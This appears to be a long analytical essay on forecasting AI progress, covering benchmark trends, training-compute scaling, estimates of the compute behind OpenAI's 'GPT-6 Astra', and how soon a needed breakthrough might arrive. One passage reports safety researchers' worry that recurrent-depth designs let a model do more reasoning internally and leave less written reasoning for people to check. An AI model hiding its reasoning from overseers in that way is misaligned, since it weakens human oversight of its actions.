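The jump on FrontierMath Tier 4 from 5% to 97.6% on a revised version of the tier doesn't imply that progress sped up during those 14 months. If most problems in a test are about equally hard, a steadily improving model's score will stay near zero for a long time, rise quickly, then level off near 100%. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated, so it can no longer measure improvement. And since each problem has a definite answer, even a perfect score would leave most of the abilities on Hassabis's list untested.

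The **Remote Labor Index** is the closest of the three to OpenAI's charter definition of AGI. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, and Anthropic gave the 41.3% figure when it announced Claude Fable 5.2. The odds of success rose 27-fold in 13 months, from about 1:39 to 7:10. Another 27-fold increase would bring the score to about 95% by the end of 2027. That extrapolation uses only two points, and the remaining projects may be hard in ways the earlier ones were not. The increase also depends heavily on one model, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% in Anthropic's table.

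A model that scored 95% on the index might still be unable to do most jobs. In a freelance project, the client has already decided what to ask for, and the project ends when the freelancer delivers the work. A model could therefore complete almost every project on the index and still lack continual learning.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference between benchmarks and ordinary work is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of research task that models complete 80% of the time at OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark extrapolations imply. Length is measured by how long a person would need. The extrapolations were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

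A constant gap would only delay the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task length doubled every three months, the delay would be about 15 months. But Naam reports that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Five months is a short period, but if the gap keeps growing, benchmark trends will become steadily worse guides to when models can do real research.

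### Whether the inputs can keep growing

The compute used to train individual models has grown less than many people assume. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 1e26 FLOP. In many cases it used far less, and some of these models were the best in the world at release. 1e26 FLOP is only about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied training compute by about 125 in three years.

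This partly supports the scale-only view, because companies have far more room to enlarge their training runs than the usual trend suggests. A GPT-6-scale run would use at least 2,000 times as much compute as these models did. But if models improved this much with so little extra training compute, much of the improvement must have come from better methods and data. Companies also use compute to run experiments, generate training data and serve users, so their total use can grow quickly while individual training runs stay fairly small.

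The supply of human text is a more obvious limit, since good text may run out this decade. Todd considered this the most plausible obstacle to larger pretraining runs, but the best analysis he had found suggested there would be enough data for a GPT-6-sized model by 2028. He also thought reasoning models had made the limit less important. A developer can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that reach the right answer, and train the next model on them. The check removes the first model's mistakes, so the next model does more than copy it. The fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 is some evidence that pretraining still improves models.

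But generated material helps much less in fields where a program cannot check it, so a shortage of human text could slow progress there while mathematics and programming continue to improve.

### Ord's argument about rising costs

Ord argues that two of Todd's drivers, reinforcement learning and longer thinking, soon become very expensive. He began with OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute for thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Both scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute.

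The early gains still added little to total training compute, because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110. Once reinforcement learning also uses 100 units, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had almost reached the point where further increases in reinforcement learning would greatly raise total compute.

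*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, also by Ord and from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a likely reason for the poor returns. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Longer thinking has a different problem, because it adds to the cost of every answer. A company that gets better answers by having its model write 30 times as much will pay roughly 30 times as much for each one.

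Critics have replied mainly with evidence about costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) finds Ord's framing useful but argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast, and that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin. Redwood Research compared the cost of AI with that of human workers on METR's tasks and found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost did not rise from one leading model to the next. When the analysis capped spending on AI at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete still doubled about every three months.

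More recent models may also make better use of extra thinking than o1 did. Tillman (2026) reports in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some keep improving with far more compute than they used on any single task in training. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Each problem took an average of three hours of its "Pro-level" compute, according to thezvi in *AI #189*. That probably costs much less than paying mathematicians to work on the same problems for years.

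These replies show that rising costs had not stopped progress by late 2026, but Ord could still be right about the returns from each tenfold increase, since falling prices and better methods can hide poor returns for a while. He expected an appreciable slowdown mainly from 2027. If the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising by 14 points a year through 2028 without a new kind of training, his argument will look much weaker.

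### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will probably keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research and gave the resulting papers to expert reviewers, who unambiguously rejected them.

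In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the researcher Andrej Karpathy explains that reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, and nobody has a good one for writing or consulting. Rumours in 2025 suggested that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would extend the method to all fields, but nothing concrete had appeared by April 2026.

Checkability may not be the whole explanation. Only one of Epoch AI's measures showed no acceleration after reasoning models arrived. It was based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A program can score those tasks. Epoch suggests that developers had not focused their training on that kind of set-up. If so, some gaps reflect where companies have directed their effort.

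Todd considered poor performance on open-ended tasks the strongest argument against his forecast. He replied that people can usually break a long task into shorter ones, and that reasoning training had already improved models somewhat in other fields, such as law. He now has better evidence from the Remote Labor Index, where the share of freelance projects that models complete to a professional standard rose about 16-fold in 13 months, even though many such projects have no automatic test of quality.

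The rejected papers are evidence about a slightly different skill, because a researcher has to decide what is worth finding out, whereas a freelancer starts with a brief. Models may therefore be getting much better at work that is hard to grade while remaining poor at work without a stated goal. If so, that weakness matters little under a definition of AGI based on paid work, but a great deal under Hassabis's definition.

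It also matters for Amodei's claim that AI will speed up its own development. Much of AI research is checkable, because researchers can measure a model's loss and the speed of a training run. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, similar to the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the models dramatically different in nature. The advances Pachocki describes could improve abilities that developers already measure, but it is less clear that they would produce an ability nobody yet knows how to test.

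### What text prediction leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it does not measure anything a model gains at that stage. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives the figures he used. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

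| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI improved the score by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, which used roughly ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

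Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning in written steps greatly increases ability without lowering the loss. He can still argue that OpenAI needed a base model as good as GPT-4 before reasoning training helped much. Kaplan's figures are therefore evidence against the idea that better prediction is sufficient, but it could still be the main requirement. The figures are not evidence against scaling in general, because companies have scaled reinforcement learning too.

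### What "scale alone" can mean

Hardly anyone who says that scale is enough means using more compute and data with no new methods. GPT-4.5 was the nearest thing to a test of that literal version, and the result was disappointing. If GPT-4o took about as much compute as GPT-4, and each further tenfold increase had also added 10 points, OpenAI would have needed roughly 160 times GPT-4's compute to match o3 by scaling alone. No company could have trained such a model in 2024.

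Most supporters also include ordinary algorithmic progress, which is difficult to separate from scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A network design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, might save 10% of the compute in a small training run but make a very large one four times as efficient. Most of that gain requires both the new design and the larger run, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

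Some supporters also count any new kind of training that comes next as scaling. Amodei has said that the thing being scaled changes occasionally, which fits the move from pretraining to reasoning. Todd observed that new drivers like reasoning models had appeared roughly every one to two years, and projected at least one more within four years. He is therefore partly forecasting discoveries, and his forecast is closer to Hassabis's than the phrase "scale is enough" suggests. The two differ mainly on whether the next discovery needs to be as major as the transformer.

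Forecasts based on benchmark trends rely on the same assumption. The rise of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. Anyone who extends that trend to 2030 is assuming that new methods will keep arriving, or that existing ones will keep giving similar returns for another four years.

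## The forecast of a GPT-6 around 2027 and the model that came in 2026

In autumn 2025, a small group of forecasters expected OpenAI to release GPT-6 in spring 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about half a year earlier. People had used "GPT-6" to mean a product name, a level of ability or an amount of training compute, so the early release does not necessarily mean that scaling went faster than expected. Whether Astra has the ability people expected of GPT-6 is disputed, and a model trained with the amount of compute they expected is still years away.

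### Three meanings of GPT-6

OpenAI decides which model gets the name GPT-6. It had already released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and it could have called the next model GPT-5.7. When Scott Alexander estimated the cost of future models on Astral Codex Ten in 2024, he warned that his figures would not apply if OpenAI gave the name GPT-6 to a model less than a full generation ahead of GPT-5.

The use of "GPT-6" to mean an amount of compute comes from the history of the series. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT until GPT-5 broke the pattern. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP. Continuing the pattern would put GPT-5 at 2e27 and GPT-6 at 2e29, so a GPT-6-scale run uses 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

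Benjamin Todd defines generations by effective compute, which includes gains from better methods, and each generation has about 500 times as much as the last. By this definition, GPT-6 has 250,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. If methods become three times as efficient every year, five years of progress multiply effective compute by 243. Actual compute then has to grow only about 1,000-fold, to 2e28 FLOP, which is a tenth of what the old pattern requires.

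Most people care mainly about ability, but it has no agreed unit. Two people could both expect GPT-6 to be as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3, and still disagree about whether a given model meets that standard, because they remember different things that the older models could not do.

### The case for 2027

The simplest way to forecast when a model named GPT-6 would come out was to use the gaps between earlier releases. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. Another gap of that length would have put GPT-6 in January 2028. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was probably also an attempt at GPT-5. GPT-4.5 came 23 months after GPT-4, and the same gap after GPT-5 would have put GPT-6 in July 2027. Forecasters also had a reason not to predict a much earlier date, because many people had expected GPT-5 as soon as November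 2023 and had been badly wrong.

They also had to guess whether OpenAI would return to larger training runs, because GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it used less because OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Epoch AI illustrates this for GPT-4.5 with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million could achieve similar performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

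OpenAI might have done better still by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI believes OpenAI had too little time, too little compute for experiments and too few good training tasks. Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and customers were waiting for GPT-5.

This saving could not last long, for the reason Ord gives. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to an equal amount in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it said a shortage of good text or training tasks might prevent this.

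The earliest date in the forecast depended on hardware. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed GPUs to serve its users and run experiments, so he thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" to use so many for one run. He did not expect a new run of that size before 2027. However, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had just started operating and was due to expand in stages.

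The new site would also help OpenAI serve a larger model. A company can run a model cheaply only if the chips holding its parameters can exchange data very fast. Nvidia's older servers connect eight chips this way, with up to 1.4 terabytes of memory in total, while its NVL72 racks connect 72 chips with 14 to 20 terabytes. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of notes on AI and its hardware, predicted that OpenAI would have to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until mid to late 2026, when it would have enough of these racks.

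If OpenAI had had its chips ready in the middle of 2026 and trained the model for four months, it would have finished in about November. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that the company waited six months between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it. With the same wait, GPT-6 would have come out at about the beginning of May 2027.

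Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, gave nearly the same date. In August 2025, a user opened the question *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025). That autumn, the median answer moved from 6 May 2027 to 9 March 2027, with a range from 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027. Only about 15 people had answered.

Metaculus normally displays the middle half of a forecast as its range. If it did so here, the group gave GPT-6 about a 25% chance of appearing before 26 September 2026. Astra appeared 23 days before that date. The median was six months too late, but the forecasters had considered a release that early fairly likely.

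They probably overestimated two delays. OpenAI trained Astra on about a quarter of the chips planned for the Texas site rather than waiting for the whole site. It also seems to have released the model soon after training it. *GPT 6*, an online tracker of the model's development, estimates that pretraining ran from about January to July 2026. The tracker also records a pause in reinforcement learning from 14 to 28 August. Last Week in AI connects this pause to OpenAI's safety rules, because Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability. Without the pause, the release might have come even earlier.

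A separate Metaculus question asked when somebody would release a GPT-6-scale model, defined as one with 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. The median of 21 forecasters was 31 May 2029, more than two years after the date forecast for a model named GPT-6. The forecasting community as a whole therefore did not expect OpenAI to wait for that much compute before using the name.

The 2029 date also fits what You told Transformer. He thought it unrealistic for companies to increase compute 100-fold every two years, since capacity would have to grow tenfold each year. A 100-fold increase every three years might be feasible, because it requires only about fivefold annual growth. Two such increases after GPT-4's release in March 2023 would take until March 2029.

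### What a GPT-6-scale run would cost

Scott Alexander estimated in 2024 that GPT-6 would cost $75 billion. He started from the costs of earlier models, roughly $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4, and from a very unreliable figure of $2.5 billion for GPT-5. Each generation had cost between 25 and 100 times as much as the last. He assumed GPT-6 would cost 30 times as much as GPT-5, which gives $75 billion.

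Alexander applied the same factor of 30 to computers and electricity, so his GPT-6 uses only about 900 times the compute of GPT-4, or 1.8e28 FLOP. Even that would take around 10 gigawatts for six months, about half the output of the Three Gorges Dam, the largest power plant in the world. The model would also need hundreds of trillions of tokens of training data, more than he thought existed. He considered data the one obstacle that money might not remove, and the one most likely to need a breakthrough.

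Nesov reached a much higher figure of $360 billion for the full 2e29 FLOP in 2028. He was responding to Todd, who had written that companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could train a GPT-6-sized model that year. Nesov's calculation has four steps:

1. Four months is about 10 million seconds. To perform 2e29 operations in that time at 40% use, the chips need a combined peak speed of about 4.8e22 FLOP per second.
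2. A rack of Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra system contains 576 processor dies, each capable of nearly 3e15 FLOP per second. The rack as a whole can perform about 1.6e18.
3. Dividing the speed needed by the speed of one rack gives about 30,000 racks.
4. At $12 million for each rack and its share of the data centre, the total is $360 billion.

The price of a rack is the least certain number, because Nesov extrapolated it from about $4 million for a rack of Blackwell chips, the generation OpenAI used for Astra. Electricity may be a bigger obstacle than money. Nvidia has announced that each new rack will draw about 600 kilowatts, so 30,000 of them would need 18 gigawatts. Nesov puts OpenAI's total computing capacity at 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025, plausibly more than 4 at the end of 2026, and perhaps 10 a year later.

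Todd's estimate for 2028 was $6 billion, a sixtieth of Nesov's. Most of the difference arises because Nesov gives the price of building the machine, which its owner can keep using after the training run. If the hardware lasts five years, a four-month run uses up a fifteenth of its life, worth $24 billion. Todd's version of GPT-6 also needs only about a tenth of the compute, so at Nesov's prices it would cost about $2.4 billion to train, less than Todd's estimate.

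| Estimate | Actual compute | Cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, 2024 | About 1.8e28 FLOP | $75 billion | Training, extrapolated from earlier models |
| Todd, for 2028 | About 2e28 FLOP | $6 billion | One training run |
| Nesov, for 2028 | 2e29 FLOP | $360 billion | Building the whole system |

*The compute figures for Alexander and Todd follow from their growth factors.*

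Their real disagreement is about whether better methods can replace so much compute. Nesov doubts that most efficiency gains hold as models get thousands of times larger, and would count on improvements of only about 1.5 times a year over that range. Five years at that rate would amount to a factor of less than 8, and Todd's GPT-6 would need about 6.6e29 FLOP, over three times the GPT-6-scale figure. Todd agreed that actual compute is the more objective measure, but still wanted to make some allowance for better methods.

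### How much compute OpenAI used for Astra

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the same number in a post on X. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) describes the GPUs as server racks, but this must be a mistake, because each rack holds 72 GPUs and 100,000 racks would hold over seven million.

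OpenAI has not disclosed the total compute, and Brockman declined to give Stratechery any details of the model's size or design. The compute can still be roughly estimated from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. A Blackwell chip performs about 2.5e15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and developers typically get around 40% of that in useful work. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days.

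100,000 chips × 2.5e15 × 0.4 = 1e20 useful operations per second

At this rate, the run would have used between 8e26 and 1e27 FLOP. That is 40 to 50 times the compute of GPT-4 and roughly 1/200 of the compute of a GPT-6-scale run.

A comparison with GPT-4 gives a similar result. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited by Transformer. Astra had four times as many chips, each about eight times as fast, so even a run of the same length would have used about 33 times the compute.

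The result depends on a few uncertain assumptions. GPT-4's figures imply that OpenAI got useful work from only about a third of its chips' capacity, so the assumed 40% may be too high. The tracker's dates suggest about 180 days of pretraining, not the assumed 90 to 120. OpenAI may also have used 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let the chips work twice as fast.

| Assumptions | Training compute | Compared with GPT-4 | Distance below GPT-6-scale |
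|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 33% use, 16-bit | 6.4e26 FLOP | 32 times | 310 times |
| 90 days, 40% use, 16-bit | 7.8e26 FLOP | 39 times | 257 times |
| 120 days, 40% use, 16-bit | 1.0e27 FLOP | 52 times | 193 times |
| 180 days, 40% use, 16-bit | 1.6e27 FLOP | 78 times | 129 times |
| 180 days, 40% use, 8-bit | 3.1e27 FLOP | 156 times | 64 times |

Even the highest figure is far below 2e29. Under the old pattern of 100-fold steps, GPT-5 would have needed 2e27, which falls between the last two rows. A model with 40 to 50 times GPT-4's compute would be about GPT-4.8 on that scale.

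It is also unclear what counts as part of a training run. Axios reports that OpenAI, for the first time, gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. A chip count for the main run may leave out the compute those models used. Epoch AI had warned in 2025 that if a large model generates the training data for a smaller one, people could reasonably disagree about whether to count both.

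The compute forecasts were mostly accurate. Epoch AI was right that OpenAI would use more compute than it had for GPT-4.5, which took about ten times as much as GPT-4. You's prediction of no new 1e27 pretraining run before 2027 was about right or slightly too late, depending on how long Astra's run lasted and how much of it was pretraining. Nesov's date for a new flagship, mid to late 2026, was closer than the Metaculus median, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra is as large as he expected.

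Infobae estimates that the run cost $500 million to $1 billion, at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. By that estimate, OpenAI produced a model called GPT-6 for about 1% of Alexander's price, mostly because it used far less compute than he had assumed.

Huang expects OpenAI to use 400,000 GPUs for its next model. If those are the same kind of chip and the run lasts four months, the run will take about 4e27 FLOP, twice what the old pattern required for GPT-5. Infobae calculates that the site would need about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling. If compute kept growing about fivefold a year from Astra's level, and somebody paid for it, a company would reach GPT-6 scale around the end of 2029, seven months after the Metaculus median.

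### Whether Astra has the ability of a GPT-6

Brockman called Astra a "generational leap", and some results in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, fit this description. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science, scientific work on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench, workflows with many steps | 18.1% | 41.4% |
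| OpenScore String Quartets, reading sheet music | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench, biology | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a mix of tests | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra more than doubled Sol's score on some tests but barely improved on others. On the broad index in the last row, it gained 0.3 points and remained behind Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7). Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives similar results from the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Astra at 166, Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. The four-point gain over Sol is only about three and a half months of progress at the usual rate. Epoch AI later put Astra at 169, probably because it refitted the index with new results.

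This comparison somewhat understates Astra's advance, because Sol was already several updates ahead of the original GPT-5. A company that releases a new model every few months will rarely show a large jump from one model to the next, even if it makes as much progress over two years as before.

Todd's scale measures progress since GPT-4, so frequent releases don't affect it. Astra came three and a half years after GPT-4. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they contributed a factor of 47, and Astra has about 2,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, which would make it about GPT-5.2. If they became six times as efficient each year, the higher estimate, it would be about GPT-5.6. Neither figure includes a separate bonus for reasoning training, which Epoch AI estimated was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Including that bonus with the higher estimate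 gives roughly 250,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, which is a GPT-6 by Todd's definition. But the calculation may count some improvements twice, and it combines three uncertain numbers, so it can't establish whether Astra's name fits that definition.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman ended the press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Franzen (2026) went further in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* and wrote that OpenAI itself thinks Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. However, OpenAI's announcement makes no such claim, and Business Standard found no formal statement of this view in the launch materials.

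Brockman was more tentative in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch. "Maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model," he said, and predicted that with one of them OpenAI would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This is a forecast about what people will agree to call AGI, and it doesn't commit him to a particular test or date.

OpenAI had good reason not to make the claim formally. Under its charter's definition, doing so would invite a comparison with workers across the economy, which the announcement doesn't provide. Astra scored 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. Without human scores on the same tasks, these figures don't show whether Astra outperforms the people who do such work.

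Other people connected with the launch disagreed about it too. Huang declared that AGI had arrived, though according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, he had also said it arrived in March. His company sells the chips, and PC Gamer mentions rumours that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so both companies had a commercial interest in claiming AGI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more cautious, writing in a post published with the release that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour".

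Brockman's view of learning matters more to the dispute about missing breakthroughs than his use of the word AGI. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that as long as the system learns from its user and adapts, it is a detail whether its memory is in the weights or even whether the model is a transformer. He said that two years earlier people would have insisted on very long contexts, but that models that write notes to themselves have gone "unreasonably far".

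So he accepts Hassabis's premise that AGI must be able to learn, but doubts that this requires a new kind of network. Astra has a new feature along these lines, which OpenAI labelled experimental at launch. When its context window fills up during a long programming job, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier windows instead of relying on a single summary. This helps it continue a long job, but the announcement gives no evidence that Astra gets better at an unfamiliar occupation over several months.

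### Scale or new methods

In April 2026, Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they would reach AGI. Five months later, the company's largest training run produced Astra, its strongest model. This appears to support his claim, though OpenAI does not credit scale alone. In its announcement, it attributes Astra to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", without saying how much each contributed.

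The most discussed new method is recurrent depth, which OpenAI has not confirmed using. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that Astra has a more efficient design, in which the network passes a token through some of the same layers several times before producing output. The model can then do more computation without storing more parameters. Safety researchers were worried because a model that does more of its reasoning internally can write down less of it for people to check.

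Even if the reports are right, this is probably not a breakthrough in the sense used here. Raschka (2026) points out in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that making a model larger would have the same effect on its need for written steps. Pachocki also played down the change, saying in a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Recurrent depth may save a lot of compute, but a method that gives the same results as a larger model is ordinary algorithmic progress unless its advantage keeps growing with scale.

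Astra improved most at using computers, and that improvement seems to have come mainly from more reinforcement learning on a new kind of task. Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for this purpose. The Macs would give the model real programs to practise on, rather than do the training calculations, and the training software could then reinforce the attempts that worked. OpenAI also describes targeted training for professional settings. The general method dates from o1 or earlier, so a supporter of the scale-only view could fairly count this as scaling. But it takes a lot of engineering, and practice with spreadsheets may not make a model better at choosing a research question.

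A rough calculation suggests that compute accounts for less than half of the improvement since GPT-4. OpenAI gained about 10 points on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index when it used ten times the pretraining compute for GPT-4.5. At that rate, 40 to 50 times the compute would add 16 or 17 points. GPT-4o, which had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, scored 127 on that version, and Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's, a difference of 39 points. The two versions may not match exactly, and part of Astra's compute went into reinforcement learning, which could add more points for the same compute. Still, compute could account for the whole gain only if better methods and data mattered much less than they seem to.

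Anthropic's models are further evidence that larger training runs don't reliably produce the best model. The company used less than 1e26 FLOP to train most of its 2026 models. If Fable 5.1 was one of them, OpenAI used around ten times as much compute on Astra to score two points higher on Epoch AI's index. Astra still trailed in software engineering, though it had a clearer lead in mathematics. Anthropic may simply have had better methods or data. Large training runs are also becoming common. xAI passed 1e26 FLOP with Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI expected about 30 models to have done so by the start of 2027.

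None of this shows that AGI needs a new idea. Most of the improvement in methods seems to have come from work that companies were already doing, such as reinforcement learning on more kinds of tasks. Astra is good evidence that this work and a moderate increase in compute can produce large gains within a year. It is much weaker evidence about what 2e29 FLOP would do, since OpenAI has covered less than half of the distance from GPT-4's compute to that level, even on a logarithmic scale.

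The planned run on 400,000 GPUs should provide a little more evidence. If extra compute raises the score at the same rate as it did for GPT-4.5, using four times Astra's compute would add only about 6 points to the index, or about five months of progress at the recent trend. A much larger gain would probably come mostly from better methods. OpenAI could test this directly by training smaller models, some with Astra's methods and some with its successor's, using the same amount of compute for each, but outsiders would learn from the test only if OpenAI published the results.

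## How soon a missing breakthrough could arrive

Since 2012, AI has had a major breakthrough about once every five years by a strict count, or once every two and a half years by a loose one. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs another has to decide whether those rates still apply. AI companies have far more people and chips than they had in 2017, and AI has begun to make discoveries. But the easier ideas may be gone, and some research takes a long time however many people work on it.

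### If scaling stalled

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that even if language models can never become AGI, AGI may not be far away. He starts from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally revolutionary successor is nine more years. For a successor to modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years.

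In its usual form, the law says that after T years without a successor, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

T / (T + t)

The chance that the transformer still has no successor after three years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that one arrives by then. For deep learning, the chance of a successor reaches 25% after about five years. Alexander observes that people who believe in language models expect AGI to take roughly that long anyway.

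However, the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance as large as the transformer is more than 27 years away, and a 25% chance that the next one as large as deep learning is more than 48 years away. The formula gives good reason to doubt that AGI must be far off, but little reason to expect it soon. It also counts any advance of the right size, whether or not AGI needs it. Reasoning models, for example, were a large advance but did not solve continual learning. If only one in two breakthroughs supplied something AGI still needs, the wait would be about twice as long.

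Alexander treats his figures as an upper bound, partly because he thinks companies don't need a new approach, and won't risk one, while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, one of which would work, and progress would continue from where it left off.

OpenAI developed reasoning models without waiting for a stall, releasing o1 five months before the disappointing GPT-4.5. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly argued that companies racing to AGI must already be working on every available approach. Sam Altman has said he would bet that somebody will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, and that he would use AI to help look for it. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus interprets this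 as an admission about AGI, but in the passage Marcus quotes, Altman says only that such an architecture probably exists.

If companies are already searching for the missing breakthrough, they could find it before any stall, but a stall would add less effort to the search than Alexander expects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. Cancelling every final run would therefore have increased the compute for experiments by only a ninth. Most of the extra effort would have to come from people and experiments now devoted to refining language models. That could still be a lot, unless the stall also drove away the investors who fund the research.

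### More researchers and harder ideas

Alexander's other reason for optimism is the growth of the field. He accepts that ideas may get harder to find, but fields also gain researchers, and in his view the two effects usually cancel out. According to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, staff at the leading AI laboratories grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025, and the total supply of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

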